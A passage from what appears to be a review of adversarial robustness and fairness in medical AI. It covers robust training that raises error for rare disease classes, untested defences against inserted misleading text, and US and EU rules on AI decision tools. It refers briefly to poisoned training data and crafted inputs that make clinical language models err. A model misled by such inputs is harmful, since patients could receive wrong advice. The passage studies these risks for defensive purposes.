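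In adversarial training, developers train a model on altered inputs so that it learns to answer them correctly. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, proved that this kind of robustness can reduce accuracy more for some classes than for others. They studied a simple case in which a classifier uses a flat boundary to separate two overlapping clouds of points, one for each class.

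In one of their examples, each point has 52 measurements, and one class is about 7.4 times as common as the other. Four strong measurements average 1 in the rare class and −1 in the common class. The other 48 are weaker, averaging 0.5 and −0.5. The best ordinary classifier uses all 52 and misclassifies less than 0.1% of each class.

An attacker who can shift every measurement by 0.75 can reverse the average of a weak measurement, so the best robust classifier ignores all 48 weak measurements. It also treats each strong measurement as worth only 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. With so little dependable evidence left, the base rate dominates and the boundary moves toward the rare class. Even without an attack, the robust classifier gets 50% of the rare class wrong, but still less than 0.1% of the common class.

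This example is extreme because of the numbers used, and when both classes are equally common, the robust classifier loses accuracy on both alike. The classes are also possible answers, such as "disease" and "no disease", not groups of patients, and Hu and colleagues explicitly left out differences in robustness between groups. But the result suggests an indirect risk. If robust training makes a model miss more cases of an uncommon disease, most of the harm will fall on the patients most likely to have that disease. It is not known whether this happens when developers train large language models on altered clinical notes, since the proofs cover only flat boundaries.

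### Defences and patient groups

None of these defences has been convincingly tested by patient group. Feng and colleagues broke down their main results by model and type of inserted text, and the results for warnings about invented medical tests are overall rates. Koo reported some results by group for the prompting method tested on hospital notes, but did not show that any gap between groups narrowed. The steering experiment on MedGemma did not divide patients into groups.

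An average improvement can hide a growing gap between groups. Suppose a defence cuts the flip rate from 20% to 2% in one group and from 24% to 8% in another of the same size. The overall rate falls from 22% to 5%, but the robustness gap grows from 4 to 6 percentage points, and the second group's flip rate rises from 1.2 times the first group's to four times. Because both groups are better off, the wider gap hardly justifies withholding the defence, but it is a reason to find out why the defence works less well for the second group.

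The evidence harness could plausibly help some patient groups less than others. Removing its reference pages lowered accuracy by 9 to 14.5 percentage points, and those pages come from published case reports, which may contain less detail about how a disease appears in some groups. Feng and colleagues could check for such a difference by breaking down their existing results by the age and sex stated in each case.

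### US rules in December 2026

The US rule closest to this problem is 45 CFR 92.210 (*Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*, eCFR, 2024). It forbids health organisations that receive federal funding from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". The term covers any tool they use to support clinical decisions, so it includes language models.

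Since May 2025, these organisations have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs measuring any of those characteristics, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. The definition of national origin includes a group's linguistic characteristics, so a hospital could face legal problems if its model gave worse advice to Somali speakers.

The civil rights office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote in a letter on AI that the rule does not prescribe which steps an organisation must take. It is also unclear when a language model has an input that "measures" sex or race, because its input is text. A note that states the patient's sex seems to qualify, but a message whose style only suggests it may not. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to such a message. The rule covers federally funded health programmes, so it may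 not protect patients who consult a commercial chatbot at home.

In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the wider regulation that extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity. The court left Section 92.210 in place, and an HHS notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed that the remaining provisions are still in force.

HHS has proposed removing a separate transparency requirement. According to Healthcare Dive, vendors of health software must currently provide a "model card" for their AI tools, describing the training data and maintenance to reduce biased or faulty output. The HHS technology office argued that it had no public evidence that the cards had improved patient care. California's attorney general opposed the proposal in March 2026 (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration’s Proposed Slashing of Healthcare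 AI Transparency*, 2026). Even if the cards have not yet helped patients, a hospital without them would find it harder to identify the risks that section 92.210 requires it to look for.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, comes closer to asking for the relevant tests. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is draft guidance for manufacturers who want to market AI devices. FDA recommends analysing performance by sex, age, race and ethnicity, among other factors, and, where feasible, testing whether results are repeatable, according to FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025). Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* lists poisoned training data and inputs crafted to deceive the model among the threats that manufacturers should address.

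A manufacturer could combine these recommendations and report attack success by patient group, but FDA does not specifically ask for that. The guidance was still a draft in July 2026, labeled "Not for implementation", and even a final version would not be binding. FDA has put the final version on its B-list, for guidance it will publish if resources allow. Such tests are clearly needed, since a survey cited by Omar and colleagues found that none of the FDA-approved AI decision support tools it examined had included a bias evaluation.

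Some software for doctors is exempt from device regulation. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), one condition is that the software should let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. In 2026 FDA relaxed a different condition. It now intends not to enforce device requirements against some software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one option is "clinically appropriate", a term it did not define. Barrit and colleagues' results raise doubts about this approach, because their physicians had the expertise and authority to reject the advice but often followed it anyway.

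### The EU's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act has more explicit robustness requirements. Article 15, as adopted in 2024, requires "high-risk" AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must guard against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model err. Many AI medical devices count as high-risk, as do systems for triaging emergency patients.

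These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, and National Law Review names medical devices among the affected products. The new date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, gives the same dates in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The duties for stand-alone systems were originally due to start in August 2026.

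The Act will also require technical documentation of a high-risk system's accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom it is meant to be used. These figures would not show robustness by group, since a model can be equally accurate for two groups but less robust for one of them, as in the drawing by Nanda and colleagues. The US rule, the FDA draft and the AI Act do not expressly require anyone to report flip rates or attack success by patient group, though a US hospital could measure them as part of its "reasonable efforts" under section 92.210.
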